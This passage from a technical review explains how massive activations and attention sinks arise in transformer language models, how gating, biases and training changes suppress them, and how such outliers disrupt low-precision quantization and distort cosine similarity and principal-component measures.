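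A gate on the values cut the largest activations by 88 percent but attention to the first token by only 36 percent, from 46.7 to 29.7 percent. Qiu, Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that sinks don't require massive activations, but they overstate the contrast by saying that the gate didn't reduce attention to the first token.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7-billion-parameter model. Gates that depended on the current hidden state lowered the sink ratio to 4.5–6.4 percent and the largest activation to about 200, but only when each head had its own gate. Gates that depended only on position or were learned constants left the sink ratio above 41 percent. Whether a head switches off evidently needs to depend on context, and a sink makes this possible because the current token's query determines how strongly it matches the sink's fixed key.

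Gating also seems to help when a model reads texts longer than those it trained on. Qiu, Wang and colleagues extended the context of two models to 128,000 tokens, four times their training length, and the gated one scored 58.8 on a retrieval benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the ungated one. Before the extension, the two had scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens.

An explicit attention bias takes a different approach. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head an additional learned key and value that belong to no token. With k′ for the learned key, the weight on a real token s becomes

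$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_h})}{\exp(q_t\cdot k'/\sqrt{d_h}) + \sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_h})}.$$

The head can now send its spare attention to k′, so the model no longer has to turn any token into a fixed key. Qiu, Huang and colleagues review this and similar designs and report that sinks on real tokens disappear. They also report that GPT-OSS, which has a learned sink of this type, lacks massive activations, although Chen, Tian and colleagues disagree in their survey, as mentioned earlier. The head still needs a sink, which the bias moves into the parameters, whereas a gate removes that need.

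### Hybrids and residual variants

Hybrid models use softmax attention in only some layers, so they can show whether spikes are tied to it. Su and colleagues examined ten hybrids with one softmax layer in every twelve. For at least 99.4 percent of the softmax layers and texts they checked, the sink token's largest activation since the previous softmax layer came immediately before that layer. In one model, layer 11 wrote a large value into a single entry of the sink token's activations. Later tokens attended heavily to the sink token in layer 12, a softmax layer, which then subtracted most of the value.

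They also trained hybrids with a single softmax layer at different depths. The spike moved with the layer, which is stronger evidence of a link than the two merely coinciding. When softmax layers are closer together, the values fade less between them. In the larger hybrids built on Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, the level between two spikes was 18 percent of the smaller spike when one layer in twelve used softmax and 78 percent when one in three did. An ordinary transformer uses softmax in every layer, so its long plateau is what one would expect from this pattern.

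Qiu, Huang and colleagues obtained a consistent result with their two-billion-parameter models. The largest activation was 6,000 in the model with only softmax attention, 1,800 in a hybrid of softmax and linear attention, and 510 in the model with only linear attention. The value of 510 came from dimensions that were large across tokens, not from massive activations on single tokens.

Rizwan and colleagues tested Attention Residuals, a component of the Kimi K3 model that changes the residual stream by letting a layer weight each group of earlier layers separately instead of reading their plain sum. They compared four models of about a million parameters each, including hybrids with and without this change, and found that attention to the first token and the size of the largest activations varied independently. The result may not hold for larger models, partly because gating did not have its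 published effect on sinks in these small ones. They also found that a different training objective removed almost the entire sink without any change to the architecture.

### Rival accounts of their function

Massive activations are avoidable, but standard training produces them so reliably that researchers have looked for a purpose. The explanations below are partly compatible, because some concern attention sinks and others concern the size of the activations.

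Sun, Chen and colleagues regard massive activations as constant biases, mainly because replacing these activations with their averages does no harm. The success of explicit attention biases fits this view. But the word "bias" suggests that the constant adds something useful to the output, and the sink adds little because its value vector is short. In most sink heads, the constant seems to matter more for drawing attention away from other tokens.

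Su and colleagues replaced the large values in two hybrid models with channel averages, and retrieval accuracy fell. This doesn't contradict the result from Sun, Chen and colleagues, because the two experiments test different things. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced each massive activation with its own average, which preserves the activation. Su and colleagues describe their replacement as suppressing the spikes, so their averages must have been much smaller than the spikes.

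Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and with enough averaging all tokens would end up with similar vectors. Barbero and colleagues proposed in 2025 that sinks prevent this by limiting how much tokens mix. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* builds on this idea and divides a model into three phases: broad mixing in roughly the first fifth of the layers, little mixing up to about 85 percent of the depth, and more local attention at the end. The paper measures mixing by the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a token attends to many others evenly. Entropy was high in the early layers and dropped sharply where massive activations appeared. In Pythia-410M, the strength of the sinks in the middle layers varied with the prompt, but early mixing did not.

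This evidence is mostly correlational, and part of it follows from the definition, because a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token has low entropy. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found far fewer sinks in models trained only on long contexts, where one might expect more if the main danger were too much averaging, since there is more to average. The proposal may still be right about what sinks do in ordinary models, but nobody has shown in these experiments that tokens become too similar when sinks are missing.

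Qiu, Huang and colleagues explain both sinks and large columns as ways of rescaling everything else. A sink's large exponential enters the softmax denominator and reduces the weight of every other token, and a large column has the same effect on other columns in RMSNorm. To test whether models need this rescaling, they capped the residual stream during training. Without gates, training diverged with caps of 10 and 100, and a cap of 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. With gated attention, a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Most of the instability therefore came from disrupting attention, and an explicit gate largely prevented it.

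They also showed that the large values can move into the parameters. They added a learned scale for each dimension before RMSNorm, which let the model amplify chosen dimensions. In a model with gated attention, this reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and improved the loss by 0.003. The amplified values still existed inside the normalization step, so the scale mostly moves the outliers rather than stopping the model from using them.

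Rescaling explains less about massive activations in trained models. When Su and colleagues deleted the spikes from hybrids but kept RMSNorm's original divisor to stop the ordinary entries from growing, accuracy still dropped substantially. The spikes themselves must therefore matter, perhaps because later heads use them to form the sink's key. The DynamicTanh models also had many sinks, even though they did not normalize across dimensions.

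Sun, Canziani and colleagues see the pairing of spikes and sinks as a by-product of architecture. Blocks in a standard model take normalized inputs, but the size of their outputs isn't limited, so values can accumulate, and RMSNorm happens to turn the result into a convenient constant. Their evidence is that one can suppress either phenomenon without worsening perplexity. This rules out the strong claim that language modeling requires them. But massive activations may still be useful where they occur, and many trained models fail without them. The account also doesn't explain their size. Once the constant part of a row reaches a magnitude of a few hundred, the forward pass gains almost nothing from a larger one, yet values in the thousands are common.

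An explanation for the size may lie in the backward pass, which computes how each part of the model should change during training. Chen, Lin and Yao start from the fact that a head's output is $y_t=\sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}v_s$. The gradient of the loss L with respect to the value of token s is therefore

$$\nabla_{v_s}L = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,\nabla_{y_t}L.$$

Gradients flow back through the same attention weights that carry values forward, so a token that receives attention from thousands of later tokens collects gradients from all of them. Chen, Lin and Yao call such a token a gradient sink. In four released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and in smaller ones they trained, the gradient at the input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times larger for the first token than the average for the next 31.

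RMSNorm can absorb this pressure. Because it divides a row by its root mean square, a small change to a long row has little effect on the output, and gradients passing back through it shrink accordingly. The largest factor by which it can multiply a gradient is

$$\frac{\max_j |g_j|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},$$

where the $g_j$ are the learned gains. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the root mean square is about 46 with massive activations and 0.3 without them, so they lower this limit about 150-fold. Unlike the benefit to the forward pass, this damping keeps increasing with the length of the row. In the models that Chen, Lin and Yao trained, the gradients that attention amplified most were also the ones that RMSNorm reduced most, and the total reaching earlier layers barely changed.

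To test whether the pressure causes the spikes, they gave the model another way to reduce it. Their change, V-scale, multiplies each value vector v by

$$\phi(v) = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C},$$

where C is a learned constant for each head. The factor is close to 1 for long vectors and close to 0 for short ones, such as those of sink tokens. It shrinks both the values and the gradients that pass through them. In a 300-million-parameter model, the median ratio between the first token's gradient and that of its neighbors fell from 40.3 to 5.6. Sinks remained strong, but the first token's row became much shorter.

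V-scale changes what the model computes, so Chen, Lin and Yao also trained a version that used the original values in the forward pass and applied the scaling only to gradients. Again, the massive activations shrank and substantial sinks remained. This explanation of why spikes become so large has the most direct experimental support, because the control changed only the training signal. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and they studied only dense Llama-like designs. They don't exclude other influences, such as the optimizer or the training data.

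The effects of gates fit both the gradient account and the idea that sinks let heads do nothing. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* shows that a gate on a head's output also multiplies the gradients that return through it. In Pythia-410M models trained with and without such gates, gating reduced the average attention to the first token from 8.4 to 1.3 percent, the relative size of that token's value gradient from 25.4 to 5.7, and the largest activation from 320 to 67. Since all three fell together, the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations. A gate on the values reduces gradients to the sink's value without giving the current token a way to switch the head off. That could be why, in Qiu, Wang and colleagues' experiment, it shrank the activations much more than it weakened the sink.

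The models trained only on long contexts are harder to explain. If sinks create the pressure that makes spikes grow, models with few sinks should have small spikes, but these had a sink ratio of 8 to 13 percent and spikes around 40,000. The sink ratio counts only heads above a threshold, so it could miss a lot of attention spread over many weaker heads. Measuring the first token's gradients in such a model would show whether the pressure is still there.

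## How outliers break low-precision arithmetic, and the remedies

Language models usually store and multiply numbers in 16 bits. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that moving weights and activations to 8-bit integers halves the memory and nearly doubles the speed of matrix multiplication. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so a group of activations has to share a scale that maps them onto those values. One very large activation can make the scale useless for the rest of its group.

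### Rounding with one shared scale

The simplest method sets the step size from the largest magnitude in the group:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|X|}{2^{N-1}-1}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = \Delta\,q,$$

where N is the number of bits, q is the stored integer and $\hat{x}$ is the value the model ends up using. With 8 bits, q runs from −127 to 127.

In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state whose largest magnitude is 2,622, the 8-bit step is 2,622/127, or about 20.6. Every value with a magnitude below 10.3 rounds to zero, including the typical value of 0.2. The 100th-largest magnitude is 11, so only about a hundred values would stay nonzero. With 4 bits, the step is 375 and only the four largest values stay nonzero.

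Most matrices in a model take a normalized copy of the residual stream as input, where the problem is milder. After normalization, the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B average 55 and −32, so an 8-bit step is 0.43, and an ordinary token's typical entry of 0.7 rounds to two steps. With 4 bits, the step is 7.9 and nearly every ordinary entry rounds to zero. The input to the last matrix of a feed-forward block isn't normalized, and *PrefixQuant* found values above 1,500 there.

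Chen, Tian and colleagues tested 8-bit rounding with a single scale on the layer with the largest activations in each of eight models from their survey. They measured the ratio of signal power to error power in decibels, where 10 means the error has a tenth of the signal's power and 20 means a hundredth. They tried setting the scale from the maximum, and also from the 99.9th percentile with everything above it clipped.

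Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose peak is only 122, scored 29.1 decibels with the maximum and 26.3 with clipping. Most models with medium or high peaks scored 10 to 14 with the maximum and 0.2 to 0.4 with clipping. Peak size wasn't the only factor, since Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also did much worse than Qwen3.5-0.8B despite fairly low peaks.

These scores can mislead because the spikes dominate them too. Suppose, as in LLaMA2-7B, that one spike token has length 2,970 and 2,047 ordinary tokens have length 19. The spike token then holds 92 percent of the total power. Setting the scale from the maximum preserves the spike but rounds every ordinary token to zero, and scores about 11 decibels. Clipping preserves the ordinary tokens but removes nearly all of the spike, and scores about 0.35 decibels. Both results resemble the survey's, but the method that erases all the ordinary tokens scores higher. The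 test shows that a single scale fails when there are large peaks, but it doesn't measure how much each method would harm the model's predictions.

### Separate scales for tokens or dimensions

More scales would confine the effect of an outlier, but a matrix product can't use just any set of them. Output k for token t is a sum over the input dimensions j. If each token has a scale $a_t$ and each column of the weight matrix has a scale $b_k$, then

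$$Y_{tk} = \sum_j X_{tj}W_{jk} \approx a_t\,b_k \sum_j q_{tj}\,p_{jk},$$

where q and p are the integers that stand for activations and weights. Both scales are the same for every term, so the chip can add up integer products at full speed and apply the scales once at the end. With a scale $c_j$ for each input dimension, the sum becomes

$$\sum_j c_j\,q_{tj}\,p_{jk},$$

and $c_j$ can't move outside it. The chip would have to rescale every term, and Xiao and colleagues explain that fast matrix routines don't tolerate slower operations in the middle of the sum.

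This limitation matters because the two kinds of outlier need different scales. Suppose ordinary values lie within ±1.1 and typically have a magnitude of 0.2. The table gives the 8-bit step for a hidden state in which dimension 7 is 60 on every token, and for another in which a single token has an entry of 2,622.

| Scales | Outlier dimension at 60 | Single entry of 2,622 |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole table | 0.47 everywhere | 20.6 everywhere |
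| One per token | 0.47 everywhere | 20.6 for that token, 0.009 for the others |
| One per dimension | 0.47 in dimension 7, 0.009 elsewhere | 20.6 in that dimension, 0.009 elsewhere |

An outlier dimension inflates every token's scale, so giving each token its own scale doesn't help. With a step of 0.47, an ordinary dimension has five levels, and a value of 0.2 rounds to zero. Xiao and colleagues saw this in OPT-66B, an open model released by Meta in 2022. Its average accuracy on four tasks was 69.5 percent in 16 bits. In 8 bits, it was 33.1 percent with one scale per table, 32.9 percent with one per token, and 69.4 percent in a simulation with one per dimension.

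By contrast, when each token has its own quantization scale, a massive activation reduces precision only for its own token, but the resulting error can still be large. In 4-bit LLaMA2-7B, Chen, Liu and colleagues found that two of 2,048 tokens accounted for 94.7 percent of the squared error after the second layer. Part of that share is due to the large norms of those tokens' vectors, since at the same relative error, a vector with 100 times the norm contributes 10,000 times the squared error. But these tokens are also the attention sinks that many heads in later layers rely on, so errors in their keys and values can affect every other token.

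### Keeping the large dimensions in 16 bits

The 8-bit method of Dettmers and colleagues splits the sum over dimensions in two. Any dimension with at least one value above 6 in magnitude goes into a set O, which the model multiplies in 16 bits. The rest stay in 8 bits, with a scale for each token and each weight column:

$$Y_{tk} \approx \sum_{j\in O} X_{tj}W_{jk} + a_t\,b_k\sum_{j\notin O} q_{tj}\,p_{jk}.$$

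Without the outliers, the largest value in a row is at most 6, so the 8-bit step is at most 0.05. The rule would also treat a dimension with a massive activation as an outlier, since a single large value is enough. Over 99.9 percent of the values stayed in 8 bits.

| Perplexity | 2.7 billion parameters | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit, one scale per table | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
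| 8-bit, scales per token and weight column | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| The same, with outlier dimensions in 16 bits | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With one scale, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 19.08, worse than the 15.91 of a 32-bit model a tenth its size. Letting the 8-bit range run from the smallest value to the largest, instead of centering it on zero, improved the score to 13.94, because a symmetric range leaves many of its levels unused when the outliers mostly have the same sign. The asymmetric range no longer helped once the outlier dimensions were in 16 bits.

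The drawback is the extra time the chip needs to separate the columns and run two kinds of multiplication. Dettmers and colleagues measured roughly a twofold speedup for matrices as large as those in a 175-billion-parameter model, but models under 6.7 billion parameters could become slower. In *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a survey of 200 works, Jokar (2026) gives this overhead as the reason mixed precision never became the main approach.

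In *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, Kaliaperumal (2026) used BERT-base to reproduce a failure that Bondarenko and colleagues described in 2021 and to compare several remedies. The task, QNLI, has two possible answers, so random guessing gives about 50 percent accuracy.

| Version of BERT-base | Accuracy on QNLI |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 89.66% |
| 8-bit, one activation scale per table | 54.33% |
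| Sensitive layers in 16 bits | 89.42% |
| Two groups of dimensions, each with its own scale | 49.46% |
| Three groups | 66.12% |
| Four groups | 86.18% |
| One scale, clipped at the 99.9th percentile | 50.54% |

The mixed-precision version kept whole layers rather than single dimensions in 16 bits, mainly the layers that write to the residual stream. Grouping is a compromise between one scale per table and one per dimension. With four groups, the sum splits into four integer sums, each with its own scale. Grouping works if the outliers end up in the same group. The paper is unclear about this, since it says the sorting step spreads outliers across groups but credits the improvement to isolating them.

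The clipping result doesn't establish Kaliaperumal's conclusion that the large dimensions carry meaningful information. Clipping a dimension that is large on every token also changes a constant the model depends on, as zeroing does. One of BERT-base's 768 dimensions makes up 0.13 percent of the values, so a threshold at the 99.9th percentile falls among the values of such a dimension. Accuracy was about 50.54 percent at all four thresholds tested, from the 99th to the 99.99th percentile. That figure and the 49.46 percent for two groups add up to exactly 100, as they would if one model always gave the first answer and the other always gave the second. The models' answers probably no longer depended on the input. The study also covers only one task and one random seed.

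### Moving the scale into the weights

SmoothQuant gets some of the benefit of a scale per dimension without putting one inside the sum. It divides each activation dimension by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the matching row of the weight matrix by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged:

$$X_{tj}W_{jk} = \frac{X_{tj}}{s_j}\,(s_jW_{jk}), \qquad s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}.$$

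The engineer computes the factors once from sample text and folds the division into the preceding normalization gains, so scaling the activations adds no computation at inference. Weights can absorb some of the unevenness because their magnitudes start out much more uniform than those of activations.

The setting α controls how much of the unevenness moves from the activations to the weights. At α = 1, the activations become perfectly even, but the weights take on all the unevenness and become hard to round. Xiao and colleagues found that 0.5 worked well for most models, and they used 0.75 for GLM-130B, which has more outliers. In the example with one dimension at 60 and others reaching 1.1, the ratio is 55. If the weights for every dimension have the same maximum, α = 0.5 reduces the ratio to √55, or 7.4, in the activations and raises it from 1 to 7.4 in the weights.

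This preserved accuracy in 8 bits for models of up to 530 billion parameters, with speedups of up to 1.56 times. It works less well for massive activations. For an entry of 2,622, the same calculation leaves a ratio of 49 in both the activations and the weights. The factor also applies to every token, although only one has the large value. Jokar reports that scaling alone isn't enough when both weights and activations use 4 bits.

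### Rotating the hidden state

A Hadamard rotation spreads an outlier evenly over all dimensions, so a spike of 2,622 in a row of 4,096 entries contributes about 41 to each. The 8-bit step for that token falls from 20.6 to about 0.3, close to the size of the ordinary values. The 4-bit step falls from 375 to about 6, which is still far too coarse for those values.

Rotation works much better on outlier dimensions than on massive activations, because outlier dimensions have smaller values. A value of 60 contributes only 0.94 to each entry after rotation. The largest entry is around 2, so the 8-bit step falls from 0.47 to 0.016.

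*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used this to run models with 4-bit weights, activations and stored keys and values. It folds the main rotation into the weights as described earlier, so the rotation adds no computation at run time. That doesn't work for the input to the last feed-forward matrix, because the entry-by-entry product just before it doesn't commute with a rotation. The model instead applies a Hadamard rotation to that input as it runs, and the matrix contains the inverse. For 4,096 entries, a fast algorithm does this with about 49,000 additions and subtractions instead of the 17 million multiplications of a full matrix. The model also applies the same rotation to queries and keys, which leaves their dot products unchanged.

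With this method, LLaMA2-70B's perplexity rose by at most 0.47. The model kept 99 percent of its accuracy on standard tasks and processed prompts up to 3.33 times faster. SpinQuant uses the same design but trains the rotation instead of choosing it at random.

Xiang and Zhang showed how much of the remaining error comes from tokens with massive activations. They compared two kinds of rotation in models with 4-bit weights and activations, then used 16 bits for those tokens alone.

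| Perplexity | Random rotation | Hadamard rotation | Random, spike tokens in 16 bits | Hadamard, spike tokens in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.71 | 6.20 | 6.10 | 6.10 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 5.92 | 5.46 | 5.34 | 5.37 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10.15 | 8.02 | 7.68 | 7.67 |

Keeping these spike tokens, often fewer than one in a thousand, in 16-bit precision removed the difference between the rotations. With 8-bit activations, the rotations performed about equally well even without this protection. Ordinary tokens must account for most of the perplexity increase that remains after a Hadamard rotation, since LLaMA2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 without quantization. Xiang and Zhang avoid keeping any tokens in 16-bit precision by fitting the rotation to sample text, with extra weight on errors in spike tokens. This lowered perplexity by almost one point for LLaMA3-70B.

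### Computing the spike tokens in advance

PrefixQuant keeps massive activations out of the low-precision computation. Chen, Liu and colleagues start every text with a few fixed tokens that often become spike tokens. For LLaMA2-7B, these are a period, a newline and the start-of-text token, which took 12 seconds to find. With this prefix, no later token develops massive activations. The researchers run the prefix through the model once in full precision and store its keys and values, which the quantized model reuses for every text.

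The spike token's vector is nearly constant, so a model loses little by reading it from storage. The heads still have an attention sink, and no token in the actual text has to serve as one. *CushionCache*, described in *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024), used the same idea a few months earlier, but it searched for the prefix one token at a time and then tuned it. According to Chen, Liu and colleagues, such searches can take 12 hours for LLaMA3-8B.

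In the second layer of LLaMA2-7B, the squared error from 4-bit rounding was 54.63 without a remedy, 7.88 with a Hadamard rotation and 0.04 with the prefix added. A test on LLaMA3-8B better shows the effect on predictions. The researchers added one technique at a time, with weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits. The 16-bit model has a perplexity of 6.14.

| Techniques so far | Perplexity, one scale per token | Perplexity, one fixed scale per table |
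|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 1,282 | – |
| With rotation | 25.0 | – |
| With a search for better scales | 11.7 | 141 |
| With prefix tokens | 7.53 | 7.93 |
| With fine-tuning | 7.23 | 7.41 |

The prefix mattered far more when all tokens shared a scale, as expected, because a massive activation then affects every token. With the prefix, a fixed scale did nearly as well as a separate scale for each token, and it takes less computation because the model doesn't have to find each token's maximum as it runs.

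In a comparison on the same model, average accuracy on five reasoning tasks was 68.2 percent with SpinQuant, 71.3 percent with PrefixQuant and 72.7 percent in 16 bits. On the harder MMLU exam questions, the scores were 51.9, 56.0 and 62.1 percent. PrefixQuant also includes rotation and fine-tuning, so the prefix doesn't account for the whole difference. The prefix doesn't replace rotation, because it doesn't reduce the dimensions that are large on every token.

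### Small blocks in 4-bit formats

Recent chips can apply a separate scale to each small block of dimensions inside the sum, which removes much of the obstacle to scales per dimension. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16 values, and the open format MXFP4 uses blocks of 32. In both formats, each value is one of 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, multiplied by the block's scale. MXFP4's scales must be powers of two, so they often fit a block poorly. NVFP4's scales are more flexible because each block's 8-bit floating-point scale is multiplied by a 32-bit scale for the whole table (*OCGQuant*, 2026).

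Small blocks reduce the need for rotation and can make it harmful. Suppose a row of 4,096 entries contains one spike of 2,622. In NVFP4, the smallest nonzero level in the spike's block is about 218, so the block's 15 other values round to zero. The other 255 blocks keep their own fine scales. If we rotate the whole row first, every entry is within about 1 of 41 or −41. The levels nearest these entries are about 14 apart, so rounding erases the ordinary values in all 256 blocks instead of one.

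*FLAMIA* (2026), a method for 4-bit attention, measured this trade-off with outlier dimensions in the keys. The table gives the cosine similarity between the 4-bit attention output and the accurate output, where 1 is perfect.

| Format | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 | 0.937 | 0.857 |
| MXFP4 | 0.749 | 0.816 |

Rotation helped MXFP4, but not enough to match unrotated NVFP4. In training, the effect was too small to distinguish from variation between runs. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found the same pattern on a smaller scale in trained models quantized with simple rounding, where rotations slightly improved accuracy in MXFP4 and slightly reduced it in NVFP4.

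The size of the rotation matters too. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) argues that rotating a whole row makes the scales of ordinary blocks too coarse, as in the worked example. It proposes rotating each block of 32 separately, so that an outlier affects only its own block. Jokar's survey also found that whole-row rotations with a fixed matrix do very badly in MXFP4, while rotations within blocks help, but it leaves the reason unexplained.

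The use of rotation in released models varies by format. Jokar found that the NVFP4 releases in the survey quantize activations in blocks of 16 and don't mention rotation. For 4-bit weights, the large mixture-of-experts releases of 2025 and 2026 use no transformation, while some other developers publish rotated or rescaled versions. So rotation is still useful when many values share a scale or when the scale must be a power of two, but the evidence for using it with NVFP4 is weak. Changing the training recipe to prevent outliers, as Park and colleagues and He and colleagues did, avoids having to decide whether to rotate.

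NVFP4 doesn't completely remove the effect of a massive activation, because its 32-bit scale depends on the largest value M in the table. A block whose largest value is m gets the scale 448m/M, stored in an 8-bit format that rounds anything below about 0.001 to zero. If M were 696,320, as in Gemma3-27B, blocks with no value above 1.5 would get a scale of zero unless the software prevented it. Normalized inputs are far from this limit because their values rarely exceed 64.

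### Limited range in FP8 and float16

Floating-point formats use finer steps for small numbers than for large ones, so they handle outliers better than integer formats do. The common 8-bit version, E4M3, has a maximum of 448 and keeps the relative error to at most about 6 percent for values down to 0.016. If we scale 2,622 to 448, a value of 0.2 becomes 0.034, which is still within that range, whereas the 8-bit integer format would round 0.2 to zero.

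Training in FP8 can still fail. To save time, many systems don't measure a tensor's maximum before converting it. The training runs in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* set each scale from the largest values of the previous 1,024 steps. A sudden outlier larger than any of those values would fall outside the representable range.

The researchers compared a failed and a successful run that used FP8 for attention as well as for the other matrix products. In the failed run, the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values departed from its usual slow growth after about 3 billion tokens. Gradient size began to spike consistently only after 12 billion tokens, and the loss diverged at around 15 billion. Monitoring kurtosis could therefore have saved most of the compute used in the run. However, the comparison covers only one failure, and the paper gives neither a threshold for an alarm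 nor an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

An early warning of divergence would be valuable because short tests can be misleading. Llama-style models with 390 million, 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters diverged after 0.7, 1.1 and 6.6 billion tokens respectively, so the larger models looked stable for longer. A redesigned 1.5-billion-parameter model with much lower kurtosis trained on 420 billion tokens without diverging. At 8 billion parameters, the new designs trained 35 to 40 percent faster than the standard model in 16 bits, but the researchers tested them for only 20 billion tokens.

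Outliers can cause errors even in 16-bit arithmetic. The largest finite number in float16 is 65,504, and activations in the Gemma 3 model with only 4 billion parameters peak at 245,760. A value beyond the limit becomes infinity. When RMSNorm divides infinity by an infinite root mean square, the result is "not a number", which spreads through later computations. Owen and colleagues describe reports of infinities and invalid gradients when people ran or fine-tuned Gemma 3 in float16. They used 32 bits for these models in their experiments.

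The other common 16-bit format, bfloat16, has almost the same range as 32-bit numbers, so it can hold these values, but it has fewer digits of precision. Near 696,320, the peak activation in Gemma3-27B, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 4,096 apart, so a block that adds less than about 2,000 to that entry leaves it unchanged. This probably does little harm, since the model uses a massive activation as a constant.

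## How outliers dominate cosine similarity, principal components and entropy

Besides causing errors in low-precision arithmetic, outliers distort common measures of hidden states. Researchers compare hidden states with cosine similarity, and they use principal components and entropy to estimate how many dimensions a model uses. All three depend on squares or products of activations, so a few large values can outweigh thousands of small ones. Cosine similarity is most vulnerable to a dimension that is large on every token, and a single hidden state with a large norm can dominate the principal components.

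### Cosine similarity as a sum over dimensions

The cosine similarity of two tokens' vectors x and y is

$$\cos(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{x_j\,y_j}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each dimension contributes one term to the similarity, so averaging that term over many pairs of tokens gives the dimension's share of the average similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia.

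| Model | Layer | Average similarity | Share from the top dimension | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

In Word2Vec and GloVe, older systems that give each word one fixed vector, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.1, and no dimension contributed more than about a tenth of it.

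Earlier work had found that two random tokens in GPT-2's last layer have a cosine similarity close to 1, as if all the vectors lay in a narrow cone. The table shows that the cone lies along one or a few coordinate axes. In the last layer of XLNet, for example, dimension 667 has a mean of 180, while the other 767 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.77 and so a combined length of about 21. If two tokens both have 180 in dimension 667, their cosine similarity is about 0.99 even when their other entries are unrelated.

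A constant offset like this would raise every pair's similarity by about the same amount, so the most similar pairs would still rank highest. The ranking can change when the large dimension also varies between tokens. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension, recomputed all the similarities and measured how much of the original variation the new values explained (r²). In BERT's layer 11, r² was 0.046, which means the tokens ranked as most similar are mostly those that match in one dimension out of 768. In XLNet's last layer, r² was 0.028. In GPT-2's last layer, it was still 0.82 after removing one dimension, but only 0.23 after removing three.

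The dominant dimension often tracks something unrelated to meaning. The highest-variance dimensions responded strongly to periods and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between first-position tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 between tokens elsewhere. Periods and first-position tokens also carry massive activations in other models.

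The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity don't necessarily matter much to the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions barely changed the predictions. This may be because a large dimension adds nearly the same amount to every vocabulary token's score, and adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the output of softmax. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT fails without two of its dimensions, but this doesn't contradict the milder effect above, because they disabled the dimensions in every layer rather than in one layer near the end.

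A simple correction is to standardize each dimension before computing similarities, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. To test this, the researchers averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the similarities between words with human ratings from four datasets. Standardizing improved the match in nearly every layer of all four models, but not in the early layers of BERT. Subtracting only the mean helped less than standardizing in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large dimensions also have very high variance.

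Standardizing the vectors also changed a conclusion about late layers. With raw vectors, similarity scores matched human ratings less well towards the end of the network, and researchers had inferred that late layers discard word meaning. After standardization, late layers did about as well as the middle ones. Their information about word meaning was in dimensions that had little effect on the raw similarity scores.

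### Why one long token sets the first component

Cosine similarity divides each vector by its length, so a very long row counts no more than any other. Principal components are computed without this normalization, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves that a long enough row dominates them, whatever the other rows contain.

Let $B = \lVert x_1\rVert^2$ be the squared length of the first token's row and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other rows. Let $\theta_t$ be the angle between row t and the first row, and define

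$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{t\ge 2}\lVert x_t\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_t,$$

which is 0 if all the other rows are at right angles to the first and 1 if they all lie along the same line. The theorem states that the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the table X satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge B + \alpha R.$$

The proof takes two steps. The square of the largest singular value is the maximum of $\lVert Xv\rVert^2$ over all unit vectors v, so any particular v gives a lower bound. Choosing v along the first row gives

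$$\lVert Xv\rVert^2 = \sum_t (x_t\cdot v)^2 = B + \sum_{t\ge2}\lVert x_t\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_t = B+\alpha R.$$

The squared singular values add up to B + R, and each is T times an eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix. The first component's share of the total, $p_1$, is therefore at least

$$p = \frac{B+\alpha R}{B+R}.$$

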